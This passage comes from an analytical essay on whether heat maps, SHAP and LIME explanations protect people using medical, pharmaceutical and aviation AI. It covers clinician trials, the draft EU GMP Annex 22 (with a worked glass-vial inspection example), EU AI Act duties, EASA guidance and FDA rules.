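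However, someone has to think of separating the results by age, and a bias triggered by an image filter would be harder to anticipate. Validation also has to reflect the hospital where clinicians will use the model. With thresholds chosen on NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% (one of 121) at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with oedema above others fairly well, so a new threshold could have largely fixed the problem. Heat maps shown only for positive findings would not have alerted clinicians to the missed cases.

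Defenders of explanations reply that validation can miss problems that a clinician would recognise. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. On closer inspection, a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could make accurate predictions at that hospital but fail if the pattern of visits changed. Like the COVID-19 audit, this example supports using explanations to inspect a model before use, but it does not show that a busy doctor would notice the problem from an explanation of one patient's prediction.

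Other arguments for explanations do not depend on accuracy. Defenders say that doctors need explanations to contest an output and take responsibility for acting on it, and that patients need them to give informed consent. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a related worry that clinicians will treat a black box as an authority and feel compelled to follow it. Some writers call this "AI paternalism".

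The trials are mainly relevant to the claim that showing a heat map next to a prediction will protect patients from a biased model. Jabbour's trial is good evidence that Grad-CAM heat maps don't protect patients enough when the clinicians using them are untrained. Training or a different kind of explanation might protect them better. None of these trials measured whether explanations helped patients give better consent or doctors take more responsibility, and no accuracy figure can determine whether a doctor owes a patient reasons.

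The results weaken the case for using heat maps to meet that obligation. A doctor who wants to contest a pneumonia score needs a reason to think it is wrong, such as knowing that the model gives everyone over 80 a high score. The hospital can find this out by testing the model on different age groups. An 82-year-old deciding whether to accept treatment would probably learn more from that fact than from a heat map of their chest X-ray.

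Hospitals could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians' treatment decisions worse, and withholding those predictions reduced the harm. A real system would have to estimate which predictions to withhold, and confidence is only a rough guide. When Chapagai and colleagues kept the more confident half of the DenseNet's positive findings in Hanoi, the share that were wrong fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

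Withholding predictions also made clinicians more likely to fail to treat patients who needed it, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This happened among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those with experience of it.

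## The draft European rule for drug factories that names SHAP and heat maps

The clinicians in Jabbour's trial saw heat maps while diagnosing patients, but people in European drug factories may soon have to study them before a model goes into use. The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) set out how companies should make and check medicines. Under a draft addition, Annex 22, manufacturers testing a model would record which features contributed to its decisions. The draft names SHAP, LIME and heat maps as ways to do this, whereas the AI Act prescribes no explanation method.

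According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors from a working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft in cooperation with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates agree on common standards. The drafting group has 24 members from five continents, according to McGhee's (2026) summary in *Innovation and Regulation* of a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish medicines inspector whose team is revising the text.

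PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that are trained on data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning that they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. These requirements rule out large language models for such critical tasks but would allow a camera network with fixed weights.

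The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In February, EMA (2026) put the number of comments at about 1,300. McGhee gives 5,600, which may also include comments on the two other drafts in the same consultation. EMA (2026) also expected in February to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but by June publication had slipped to early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). The text was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* appeared.

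### What manufacturers would have to record

The draft's explainability section has only two clauses. Under clause 8.1, a system under test should record the features in the test data that contributed to a particular decision, such as rejecting a product. Where applicable, manufacturers should use methods like SHAP, LIME or heat maps to highlight the main features. Under clause 8.2, approving the test results should include a review of these features, to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

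Most of the other clauses are more exact and concern measured performance. An expert in the manufacturing process sets the pass marks before testing starts, and a model that does worse than the process it replaces should fail. The test data should include common and rare variations and every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect. The model's developers should not have access to this data. Where applicable, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction, and manufacturers should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low. Once the model is in use, manufacturers should monitor its performance and check its inputs for drift.

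The draft sets no pass mark for explanations. It doesn't specify who should review the features, how many inappropriate features are too many, or how to check that a heat map is faithful to the model.

The draft also does not specify the settings that determine an attribution, such as the baseline. Kernel SHAP and LIME usually test a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs on the same image can produce different scores even when the model is deterministic. A useful record would therefore include the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed.

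The draft defines a "feature" as a kind of pattern in data. In its response to the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, ISPE (2025), called this definition ambiguous and proposed "an individual measurable property or characteristic" of the data used as input. In a photograph of a vial, the pixels are the inputs and a crack is a pattern in them. A heat map scores the pixels, and the reviewer decides that they show a crack. The manufacturer should keep the maps as well as the reviewer's conclusion, because a test file that records only the word "crack" gives a later inspector the interpretation without the evidence for it.

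### A reflection on the glass

Suppose a camera model inspects glass vials and rejects the ones it classifies as cracked. A crack can let in bacteria, so accepting a cracked vial is much worse than throwing away a sound one. The manufacturer tests the model on 100 cracked vials and 900 sound ones, and the model rejects 96 of the cracked vials and 9 of the sound ones. Human inspectors had rejected 90 of the same cracked vials and 15 of the sound ones, so the model performs better than the process it would replace.

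The reviewer then looks at the heat maps for all 105 rejections. In 76 of them, the brightest area is on a crack. In the other 29, it is on what looks like a lamp's reflection near the top of the vial. Of those 29 vials, 9 are sound and 20 have a crack somewhere else.

The 9 sound vials were already recorded as mistakes, and the reflection is a promising explanation for them. The 20 cracked vials are more worrying because the test counted them as successes. If the model rejected them because of the reflection, it could miss the same cracks under a different lamp. The accuracy figures can't reveal this because the decisions were correct, and the confidence scores won't help if they are as high for reflections as for cracks.

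The 76 maps that fall on cracks don't by themselves show that the network uses the cracks. A crack may be the sharpest edge in the picture, and a method that mostly traces edges would highlight it whatever the network uses. Before trusting the maps, the manufacturer should check that they change when it replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

Several explanations would fit the 29 maps that fall on the reflection. The model may have learned to treat reflections as a sign of cracks, perhaps because someone photographed most of the cracked training vials next to a lamp. The maps may be wrong, and the model may have responded to the crack. A crack can also redirect light and cause a bright spot elsewhere in the glass, so the reflection may itself be a sign of damage.

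The reviewer can get some idea of which is right by counting reflections in the vials that the model accepted, which heat maps of rejected vials don't show. If only 12 of the 900 sound vials show a reflection and the model rejected 9 of those, the reflection is a likely cause. If 450 show one and the model accepted 441, a reflection on its own seldom leads to a rejection.

Masking the reflection is a more direct test. An engineer paints over it in every image where it appears, using the surrounding glass as a guide, and runs the model again. As a control, the engineer paints over a patch of the same size elsewhere in each image. Suppose the control changes no decisions and masking the reflection gives these results:

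| Vials | Brightest part of the heat map | Rejected at first | Still rejected with the reflection masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | Crack | 76 | 76 |
| Cracked | Reflection | 20 | 2 |
| Sound | Reflection | 9 | 1 |

The model depended on the reflection for 18 of its 96 correct rejections. Without the reflection, it catches only 78 of the 100 cracked vials, far fewer than the human inspectors did, and the manufacturer should not approve the model. If it had still rejected all 20 cracked vials in the second row, it would not have needed the reflection to catch them, and its only known fault would be a few false alarms.

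A painted patch may be unlike anything in the network's training images, although the control makes this a less likely explanation for the result. The draft also discourages manufacturers from generating test data and expects a full justification if they do. Manufacturers should therefore study the masked images separately and keep them out of the test the model has to pass.

Changing the lighting avoids both problems. The draft recommends keeping physical test objects where relevant, so the engineer should be able to photograph the same vials again with the lamp moved. The new images are real, and the test includes the camera and the glass as well as the network.

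But moving the lamp can also make a crack fainter. If the model then misses more cracked vials, the engineer won't know whether this is because the reflection has gone or because the crack is harder to see. Sound vials are a clearer test because they have no crack. If the model rejects many of them when the lamp produces a reflection and hardly any when it doesn't, reflections probably cause rejections. Before drawing conclusions from the cracked vials, inspectors should confirm that the cracks are just as visible in the new photographs.

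If the manufacturer retrains the model to ignore reflections, it will also need new test vials. The draft requires test data to be independent of the model's development, and the old vials have now influenced that development.

None of these tests shows why the vials cracked. Even if the model relies only on cracks and every heat map is faithful, the factory's staff can't learn from the model or its heat maps whether a rail on the conveyor is breaking the glass. To find out, they would have to pad the rail for some of the vials and compare how many crack with and without the padding.

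### A cheap screen or false assurance

The main argument for clauses 8.1 and 8.2 is that they can catch gross errors with little effort. Reviewing the 105 heat maps at 30 seconds each would take less than an hour. In the example, the maps led reviewers to a serious fault in a model that had passed its accuracy test.

This fault would be hard to find later, even though the draft recommends regular performance monitoring and mentions a change in lighting as something to watch for. If the factory replaced the lamp and the reflection disappeared, the model would reject fewer vials. This could look like an improvement in the glass unless inspectors also checked the accepted vials.

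Testing by subgroup could also have exposed the fault, if the manufacturer had compared cracked vials with and without a reflection. But the draft's examples of subgroups include site, equipment and type of defect, so somebody would have had to think of reflections. A heat map can suggest a subgroup that nobody had considered.

The argument against the clauses is that they may lead people to approve a model because its heat maps look right. For example, if the photographs of cracked vials were all slightly brighter than the others, the model could rely on brightness while its heat maps still highlighted the cracks. Heat maps of X-ray models similarly failed to reveal a planted blur.

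Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. In his talk, Alstrup mentioned research suggesting that people become less vigilant when they review AI outputs that are usually accurate. He was discussing language models, but a reviewer who has seen 50 heat maps in a row highlight cracks could easily have the same problem.

Some faults show up only across many cases. In the Pharmaceutical Online column, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of problems in drug manufacturing from written reports. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. The team noticed only after comparing several months of ratings that every problem at one site had been rated medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile",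 so it rated some serious problems too low.

A heat map over the words of one of these reports probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it can't highlight a missing word. Comparing results by site did reveal it, and the draft's clauses on subgroups would encourage manufacturers to make this comparison before using a model.

When a manufacturer buys a model, the supplier may also provide the explanations, and someone with a stake in the model can make explanations misleading. Under the draft, the manufacturer should have and review the documentation even if a supplier trained and tested the model. The manufacturer would be safer still if it had enough access to run the model on images it had partly masked.

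On balance, the clauses are worth keeping, but manufacturers should use the explanations they call for only to decide what to test further. Reassuring heat maps should not make up for weak test data. Clause 8.2 goes too far in suggesting that a review of features can "ensure" that a model relies on the right ones. The manufacturer could decide in advance what will trigger an experiment. For the vials, the test plan might require masking whenever the model correctly rejects a vial but the brightest part of the map isn't on the crack. Setting that rule in advance would make it harder for someone who has already seen good accuracy figures to explain away the 20 awkward maps.

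### Comments from industry

ISPE's eight-page response does not comment on either of these clauses. Its general complaint could apply to them, because it wanted the annex to state what regulators expect and let companies decide how to comply. It asked EMA to delete the examples of accuracy measures in another clause because readers might take them as prescriptive, but it did not ask EMA to delete SHAP and LIME. It also noted that the draft defines deep learning but does not use the term elsewhere, and suggested that the explainability clauses might be a place to mention it.

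Because the guideline names particular methods, a cautious company may choose one of them and assume that this is enough, whether or not it suits the model. Clause 8.1 gives SHAP and LIME only as examples, so a manufacturer could instead use occlusion, which may be easier to interpret for a vial.

The main dispute in the consultation was about the ban on certain kinds of model. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents wanted EMA to judge each use by its risk rather than prohibit technologies such as language models outright. EMA held a workshop on this in the summer of 2026. Its questions for the experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, cover adaptive models, safeguards against invented data, human oversight and security, but not feature attribution.

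If the final annex allows language models in critical work, clause 8.1 will be harder to apply. *The Ban May Not Survive. It Does Not Matter* (Drapeau, 2026) includes the SHAP and LIME requirement among those that fit such models badly, partly because a language model's stated reasons for an answer are rationalisations after the fact. A company might file those reasons as the record of contributing features, although they may not match what the answer depended on.

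## Duties to explain in the EU AI Act, aviation guidance and US device rules

Draft Annex 22 is unusual because it names SHAP. The rules for X-ray classifiers, patient monitors and aircraft systems mostly describe what people should be able to understand, and let the manufacturer choose the method. The table shows who should explain what to whom. In the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as a hospital.

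| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they explain | Attribution method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to interpret and use the outputs | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the people overseeing the system | The system's limits, and how to interpret or override an output | None, but it mentions interpretation tools |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
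| European aviation concept paper | Manufacturer to engineers, authorities, investigators and crew | How the system produces its results | Saliency maps, as an illustration |
| US criteria for decision-support software | Software maker to clinician | The basis of a recommendation | None |
| US draft on AI-enabled devices | Manufacturer to the regulator and users | What the device does and how well it works | Heat maps, as an optional display |

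The AI Act's articles are binding law, although the duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The aviation paper and the US draft are not binding. The US criteria come from a statute, which the regulator interprets in guidance.

### Instructions and human oversight under the AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must describe technical features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", so an X-ray classifier without heat maps could comply.

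Good instructions can also give radiologists information that a heat map can't, such as the risk that a threshold chosen at one hospital will miss nearly all cases of a condition at another, as happened with Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account, and a provider could reasonably count Grad-CAM as one. But supplying the tool does not show that people can oversee the system. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians shown heat maps were still less accurate with a biased model than without AI. A provider who relies on heat maps for oversight should test whether users reject wrong outputs more often when they see the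 maps.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the safety laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices are in the second group.

In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to delay the duties for both groups so that the necessary standards would be ready first (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amendment is in force. The duties for the stand-alone systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems embedded in products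 start on 2 August 2028.

A stand-alone system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A hospital could therefore still be using a system in 2029 that never had to meet Article 13.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the Act's requirements apply in full only to products in Section A. According to the European Parliament, AI in machinery products need only comply with that sector's safety rules. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore not apply directly to, for example, a camera network that stops a press when a hand comes too close.

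Medical devices were also in Section A, and Orrick reports no such move for them, so Articles 13 and 14 will still apply to them from August 2028. This could change because the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's application where a sector's own law has equivalent AI requirements.

The amendment also narrowed "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, although a system whose failure would endanger people still qualifies. A learned controller that only improves the efficiency of a factory's air compressors would probably not be a safety component, unless its failure could burst a tank.

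### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these rules that gives a right to the person affected. The text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only when the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

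The right in Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. That point includes safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the right does not cover a sensor model that helps to run a power grid. It also does not cover X-ray classifiers, patient monitors, factory machines, cars or aircraft if they are high-risk only because of the product laws in Annex I. Article 86 gives no right to the people affected by most of the sensor models that researchers try to explain with SHAP and Grad-CAM.

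Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reads this as a reference to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's provisions concern decisions made solely by automated means, so a patient whose doctor read a classifier's score before making the decision may have no right to an explanation under either law.

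It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, and its text gives no starting date.

Emergency triage is one medical use that Annex III does cover. Suppose a system scores patients' urgency from 0 to 100, and those above 50 see a doctor at once. The average score is 40. A patient with asthma scores 42 and has to wait. The patient's SHAP values are +17 for a fast pulse, −6 for a normal oxygen level and −9 for asthma.

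The patient asks whether asthma was the reason for the wait. The hospital can't tell from asthma's SHAP value of −9, because that value is an average over different combinations of known inputs. Removing it would raise the score to 51, just above the threshold. But if the hospital changed the asthma entry to "no" and ran the model again, the score might rise only to 46, and the patient would still have had to wait.

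The SHAP values also don't show what role the system played in the decision. A nurse may have checked the patient and agreed with the score, or may have had no power to change it. A useful answer would be that the system suggested the lower priority and a nurse accepted it, and that the normal oxygen level and the asthma both lowered the score, but the asthma alone did not decide the outcome. Attribution could help the hospital draft the part about oxygen and asthma, but the hospital would have to check that part by running the model. Whether people with asthma should get a lower priority is a medical question that can't be settled with the model.

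### Engineers, investigators and crew

The AI Act reaches aircraft mainly through aviation's own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. What counts as appropriate depends on who needs the explanation:

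- Engineers and certification authorities need to establish causal relationships between the model's input and output, find the model's limits and detect bias.
- Accident investigators need much the same technical detail, after the event.
- Pilots and air traffic controllers need enough to anticipate the system's behaviour, understand its actions and develop trust in it.

"Causal relationships" here means those within the model, which engineers can establish by changing an input and recording the output. An attribution can suggest which input to change, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that it can't reliably replace that test.

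EASA's nine objectives for technical explainability start with identifying who needs explanations and why. Under the third, the manufacturer should document methods that satisfy those needs. For image networks, EASA gives saliency maps and local approximation, the approach LIME takes, as illustrative examples. A manufacturer could include a heat map, but would still have to show that it met the stated need. One of these needs is to confirm the absence of unintended behaviour, which a set of reasonable-looking heat maps can't do.

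Under the other six objectives, the system should indicate how confident it is, detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was designed for, and record what investigators will need. EASA also considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance, so an explanation does not replace testing.

The recordings could be more useful than any stored heat map. Suppose that in low sun a camera network places a runway 40 metres too far left, and the aircraft lands on the grass. A heat map highlights a patch of glare on the tarmac. If the recorder kept the camera images, investigators can paint out the glare, run the same network again and see whether the error shrinks. If the error falls to 5 metres, and painting out other patches changes nothing, the glare probably caused the error.

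Investigators would still not know whether the network caused the accident. The pilot may have ignored its output, or a gust may have pushed the aircraft off the runway. EASA's last objective therefore covers the system's interactions with the crew as well as its own behaviour. Investigators would also need a flight simulation to learn what would have happened if the network had output the correct runway position, because a different output would have changed the aircraft's path and every later image.

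EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, which the second issue left out, and systems that operate with no person present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the proposed issue still separates explanations for crew from those for engineers and investigators. In a separate paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and warned that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

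EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

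For people who work with a system in real time, a good explanation may be very different from an attribution. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed controllers two programs that directed simulated traffic. One followed rules and the other optimised plans for many aircraft at once. For each aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that constrained its route. The optimising program also showed its plans.

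The controllers could check these explanations against their own knowledge, and the display let them see that the rule-based program was too cautious. They objected when it treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it at only 12 knots. At that speed, an aircraft 10 nautical miles behind would take 25 minutes to reach the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles.

The controllers found the optimising program harder to follow because it showed plans for so many aircraft. Understanding a program did not always make them trust it, and they trusted it less when they saw it repeat what they considered poor controlling. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers' comments. Procter and colleagues did not measure whether the displays improved decisions. The displays were easier to make faithful than a heat map of a neural network, because the programs already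 identify relevant aircraft as they run.

### The US test that images and signals fail

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some medical software from regulation as a device, provided that clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January.

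The law firm Covington lists the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other equipment that acquires signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
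4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A chest X-ray classifier fails the first criterion, as does software that interprets a heart monitor's waveform. Adding a heat map, or even a perfect explanation, would not exempt either one, because meeting the fourth criterion does not make up for failing the first. The exemption is therefore of little use to makers of medical sensor models.

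According to Covington, an example in the new guidance covers software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. This software may avoid enforcement if a health professional is involved, it does not analyse the image itself, and it meets the other conditions. Two programs could therefore suggest the same diagnosis for the same patient, but only the one that analysed the X-ray would be certain to need regulation as a device.

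The FDA now also holds that software for time-critical decisions may not allow an independent review. The National Law Review adds that the agency will consider the level of automation. Prescience, which warned anaesthetists of low blood oxygen up to five minutes ahead, would have difficulty meeting the independent-review criterion even if it did not read monitor signals. An anaesthetist may have time to look at a coloured bar, but not to check whether each factor belongs there.

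For software that meets the first criterion, a list of SHAP values would probably not meet the fourth. According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The FDA also expects the software's recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines. A SHAP value shows how an input affected the output, but not whether medical evidence supports that effect.

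If a developer offered the old pneumonia model as decision-support software, a SHAP list would show a doctor that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death. A description of the training data could show why: the asthma patients had received intensive care, which improved their survival.

Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI directly, although the agency presented it as AI guidance. Developers therefore have no clear statement on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a large neural network's recommendation.

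### Transparency for AI devices

Software that remains a device comes under a separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell an AI device. The draft was not yet final when FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which put the final version on the B-list, below the guidance that the agency expected to publish first.

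The draft describes transparency as making important information accessible and understandable in use. It says AI devices can be hard to understand because many models are opaque and because they rely on correlations that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action".

This wording describes a difficulty for users and does not require every correlation to have a known mechanism. Such a requirement would be a poor test, because a reader could easily invent a mechanism by which insulin harms the kidneys to fit insulin's misleading score in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. Even a plausible mechanism still needs to be tested by experiment.

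The draft mentions heat maps as a display that users might be able to turn on or off. If a device has such settings, the manufacturer should describe who can change them and how they might affect users' decisions. This is a sensible recommendation, and a company could measure the effect on decisions with a trial like Jabbour's.

The draft does not make heat maps a condition of sale, and a heat map would not meet its other recommendations. These include testing whether the device works similarly well across groups defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and preparing for changes in the input data once the device is in use. Manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

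The UK is also reconsidering its rules. In September 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published the recommendations of its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). One of the three chapters covers trust, transparency and predictability. In the foreword, the commission's chairs write that AI "has to prove its worth", and ask for evidence of its benefits, safety and wider consequences. They report that patients and the public want human oversight and clear accountability. An attribution could help someone investigate a wrong diagnosis, but it is not evidence that a device benefits patients, and it does not determine who is responsible for a mistake.

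### Three devices tested on patients' outcomes

Evidence that AI medical devices benefit patients is scarce. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
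| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, illness and return to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, so they did not assign patients or clinicians to use the device or go without it. Lunde partly blames the usual American route to market, which lets a manufacturer rely on a device's similarity to an earlier one, and partly the cost and difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

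Manufacturers may still have tested the other 1,354 devices, for example by measuring accuracy on stored images for their FDA applications. The search could also have missed trials in other registries or under other product names. Some devices, such as software that makes a scan faster, may have little effect on deaths or readmissions. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome studies, there would be only about 30 in total.

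This weakens Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that hospitals should rely on validation instead of explanations. Validation is the better protection where it exists, but the search found no sign of validation that measures patient outcomes for most of these devices, so a hospital that rejects heat maps because it prefers outcome trials will usually have no trial to consult.

Heat maps do not necessarily fill the gap. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes, so it mostly finds patients whom doctors have already treated. On stored X-rays it might have an AUC of 0.95. A hospital then randomly assigns 2,000 patients to have their X-rays read with or without the classifier, and 30 of the 1,000 in each group have a serious complication. The trial gives no sign of a benefit, although with so few complications it could miss a small benefit.

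The trial alone would not explain the result. The doctors might have ignored the classifier, or its output might have added nothing to what they already knew. If the classifier's heat maps highlight the tubes, an engineer can edit the tubes out of the images and find that most detections disappear. The manufacturer could then retrain the classifier on X-rays taken before treatment, but it would need another trial to find out whether the new version helps patients.
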